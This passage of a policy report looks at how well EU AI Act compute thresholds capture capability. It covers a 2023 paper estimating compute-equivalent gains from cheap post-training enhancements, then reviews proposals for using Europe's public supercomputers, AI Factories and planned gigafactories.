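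The report on Spain had already raised the obvious criticism that, as algorithms improve, more capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. By the research note's figures, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with between 1.4 × 10²³ and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, even without any improvements made after training.

By Bas's reasoning, though, this is not necessarily a failure. A model as good as GPT-4 is far from the frontier in late 2026, and regulators have had years to learn about its risks. Lowering the threshold to include every such model would bring in many smaller developers and divert regulators' attention from the most capable systems. The harder cases are models that are unusually dangerous for the compute used to train them, such as a small model that excels at finding software vulnerabilities.

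Supporters of compute thresholds usually defend them as a first filter. Regulators can use them to decide where to look before there is a model to test, then use evaluations to establish how dangerous the model is. Bas held much the same view, calling for other benchmarks alongside compute and a "more nuanced governance framework" around it.

This defence works only if somebody looks for the models that the filter misses. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to them, and the panel's vice-chair is now Moës, one of the early supporters of tiers. But the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in autumn 2026, and they also had to supervise the models above the threshold.

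## What did Bas's research find about computing power?

Bas had advised the AI Act's negotiators to allow for improvements made to a model after its initial training, but had not estimated how large they were. He and three co-authors estimated the size of these post-training enhancements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published in December 2023. Bas is listed last, after Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, Jean-Stanislas Denain of UC Berkeley and Pablo Villalobos of Epoch. The policy section cites many of the same works as Bas's October position paper, so he may have worked mainly on that part, but the paper does not list each author's contributions.

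### Five types of enhancement

The paper sorts the techniques into five types, which sometimes overlap:

- **Tool use:** Researchers teach a model to use other software. They fine-tuned one small language model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other tools. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of data, often to teach a specific skill.)
- **Prompting:** Users change only the text they give the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, they include a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model then reasons in the same way before it answers.
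- **Scaffolding:** A program around the model splits a task into steps and passes information between copies of the model. The LATS agent, for example, writes code, tests it, reflects on what went wrong and tries again.
- **Solution selection:** The model produces many answers and the system picks one. For maths problems, a second model (a "verifier") can rate 100 solutions so that the system submits the best.
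- **Data generation:** Researchers produce better material for fine-tuning. In one case a model wrote coding puzzles and solved them, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a maths test are worth more than ten on a general knowledge test. The authors therefore convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. The calculation has four steps:

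1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and record its score without the enhancement.
2. Record its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. With its tools, it outscored GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute and still scored lower, so the gain is more than 20. Many of the paper's estimates are lower bounds of this kind. On translation, however, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool.

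| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on a maths test | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Solution selection | Verifier | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
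| Data generation | Self-written puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The highest figure was about 10%, for a model that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. These figures leave out human labour, which can be substantial. For one verifier, people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

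### How reliable are the estimates?

The authors used results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. The researchers who wrote those papers had a reason to choose tests on which their technique did well. Two of the 13 estimates, including Toolformer's, compare models from different families, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the models.

A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. One method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a maths test for the model fine-tuned on scientific papers, combined with a vote among many answers. The authors say some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

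The most worrying check, in an appendix, concerns the estimate of 9 for chain of thought. That estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the gain. When the authors repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests and a meaningless result on an eighth. Chain of thought helps most with maths, and most of these tests involved less of it, so the flaw in the PaLM models doesn't explain the whole drop.

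The authors have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative when taken together. This is only partly convincing, because although random errors tend to cancel out across many estimates, favourable tests and undertrained models both inflate the estimated gains. Using lower bounds reduces them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The safest conclusion is that cheap enhancements can greatly improve performance on particular tasks. The gains from several enhancements can't simply be multiplied together, because the authors suspect diminishing returns.

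### What this means for a compute threshold

The company in the earlier worked example trained its model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If an enhancement then gives a fivefold gain on some task, the model will perform that task like one trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the threshold. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original training compute would raise the actual total only to about 8.6 × 10²⁴, so the model would still be below the threshold. It would not be as good as the model trained with more compute at everything else, though.

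Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators test models with the best enhancements available and treat the results as a minimum, since better enhancements may follow. Developers could also add a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. The buffer could be smaller for models offered as a service if developers monitored customers and stopped risky modifications.

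The EU's rule for modified models also relies on compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Commission expects such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Even above the limit, the company only has to document the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

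The enhancements in the 2023 paper all fall well below a third of the original model's training compute. The most compute-intensive used about 10%, and prompting uses none. The AI Office seems to have expected the rule to apply to very few modifications. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the office assumed no existing modification was large enough to bring a company under the rules for systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

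*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model but recommends counting only the computing power used in the large initial training run, because regulators would otherwise have to measure the model again after every round of fine-tuning. This is reasonable for a first filter, but a dangerous enhancement could go unexamined if the original provider tests only the unimproved model.

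### Reasoning models

The 2023 figures are now mostly out of date, since they come from models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1, to work through a problem at length before answering. Users gain less from asking these models for step-by-step reasoning, because they already do it. This training can also take far more compute than the fine-tuning in the survey, so "under 1%" is a poor estimate of how much leading developers now use after the initial training run.

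Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the calculations a model performs when it answers. In an early example from the paper, a version of DeepMind's coding model AlphaCode with about 300 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) made a million attempts at each problem. It beat a version with about 9 billion parameters that made a thousand attempts, a gain of more than 100. A threshold for training compute does not include the compute used for those extra attempts.

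The legal information service Lexis+ was already reporting doubts about using compute in the initial training run to measure capability while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the EU's compute threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also stresses the need for updates, as Bas did in 2023.

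Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also miss more of the smaller models that perform well with enhancements or a lot of inference compute.

### Could Europe's public supercomputers train frontier models?

In *Compute for Good*, published in September 2024, Bas and Acelas asked who should use the computing power Europe already owned. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools public supercomputers that had mainly served scientific research. It had a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027, including €2.1 billion for AI. In July 2024, new EU rules allowed it to set up "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data centres, specialist staff and user support.

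Some politicians hoped these machines would help European companies compete with the leading American developers. Bas and Acelas thought this unlikely for three reasons.

One was size. JUPITER, a German supercomputer then under construction, would have about 24,000 AI chips. The American company xAI had reportedly already built a cluster with four times JUPITER's performance, and Microsoft and Oracle were reportedly planning one with 17 times that performance. Meta expected to have 25 times JUPITER's performance by the end of 2024, but that figure covered all its AI chips, not just those in one cluster. These comparisons draw partly on press reports and company statements.

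Access was also limited. The access mode designed for AI companies offered at most 20% of the time on EuroHPC's AI machines, shared among all its users. At the earlier example's 35% utilisation rate, a fifth of JUPITER would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. This is just above the AI Act's threshold but below the estimate for GPT-4, which was already 18 months old. The xAI cluster could provide about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much.

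The cap is a weak argument, however, because companies could also apply through other modes. These offered up to 50% of the largest machines or up to 70% of all of them, though companies would compete with scientists for that time. The EU could also change the cap. Bas and Acelas replied that a drastic change would go against EuroHPC's mission of serving many users.

Finally, the leading European companies already had private compute. Mistral AI used Microsoft's cloud, and Aleph Alpha had a data centre built with NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Saari (2025) reports in *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor* that Mistral itself entered the cloud market in June 2025. Access to private compute explains why such companies might not want public compute, but it doesn't settle whether Europe should accept their reliance on American suppliers.

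### Four uses for public compute

Bas and Acelas recommended using the machines for work that large companies neglect. The EU would favour applications such as healthcare, cybersecurity and climate adaptation, especially those that reduce risks. One existing example was Poro, a language model trained on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, which outperformed all other open models in Finnish. Reviewers would screen large projects for possible misuse, since a model that helps design medicines might also help someone design a weapon.

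They also wanted to open the machines to smaller projects on trustworthy AI. The smallest request allowed in the AI mode was 7,000 node hours on a machine with four chips per node, or 28,000 chip hours. Researchers had fine-tuned Alpaca, a small language model, in 24 chip hours, less than a thousandth of that. The authors acknowledge that a whole project needs more compute than its final training run, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. They suggested a minimum of about 200 node hours.

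EuroHPC also limited inference to 10% of a project's compute, and they wanted to remove this limit. The post-training paper strengthens their case, because an evaluator testing a model with the best enhancements may have to generate a hundred answers to each question, which is nearly all inference.

The third recommendation was a compute fund for the AI Office. The Office would run some projects itself but give most of the compute to academics and independent evaluators, along with credits for using companies' models. There was a precedent in a cluster run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which had supported more than a hundred academic papers. A fund would also make the outside evaluation Bas had proposed for the AI Act more practical.

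These projects would serve as a pilot for a "CERN for AI", a joint European research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Estimates of its cost ranged from €35 billion to €120 billion over three to seven years, at least five times EuroHPC's whole budget. A pilot therefore made sense, although a few small grants would reveal little about the hardest parts, such as recruiting top researchers and protecting frontier models from theft.

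### What the EU has built since

JUPITER opened in September 2025, a year later than planned. EuroHPC chose the first seven AI Factories as part of a €1.5 billion investment, half of it from the EU, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. In October 2025, EuroHPC added six more to the 13 it had already chosen, according to EuroHPC JU (2025).

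The closest match to the report's recommendations is access for small users. In a press release, EuroHPC JU (2025) described new "Playground" and "Fast Lane" routes, which accept applications at any time and let AI projects start within a few days. But these routes are for companies, particularly start-ups, while the report was more concerned with academic and safety research. It is unclear whether the AI Office has received a compute fund. According to Datsikas (2025), in *AI Factories & Gigafactories*, the Commission was still planning a European AI Research Council, its version of a CERN for AI, in June 2025.

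The EU has chosen an approach to frontier models that Bas and Acelas advised against. Datsikas, a programme manager at EuroHPC, describes plans for up to five "gigafactories", funded jointly with private companies, to make Europe a leader in large-scale AI training. The Commission wants each to have about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER has.

Supporters of this plan argue that if European companies can train their best models only on American infrastructure, American suppliers or the US government could cut them off or dictate terms. They also expect large machines to attract researchers and companies that would otherwise go elsewhere. With enough money and political will, the EU can also address two of the report's three objections, which concern the size of the machines and the rules for using them.

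It is harder to ensure that anyone will use the gigafactories to build a frontier model. By the time a cluster equal to xAI's 2024 cluster opens, American companies will have better ones, and a European developer would also need data, staff and customers. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, ask whether the sites will become "cathedrals in the desert". Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, find that the existing factories are suitable for research on medium-sized models but insufficient for commercial innovation at scale, which is close to what Bas and Acelas had predicted.

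ICFG, a Brussels think tank, would also direct compute towards safety research and large specialised models for scientific problems. Bas and Acelas cited ICFG's work on a CERN for AI and thanked one of its authors for comments, so ICFG's support is not entirely independent.

The post-training paper's findings also support building specialised models, though Bas and Acelas did not make this argument. If cheap enhancements can match a fivefold increase in training compute on particular tasks, a medium-sized public machine can support very good models for those tasks. These techniques would not close the gap with frontier models, because the companies with the largest clusters can use them too.
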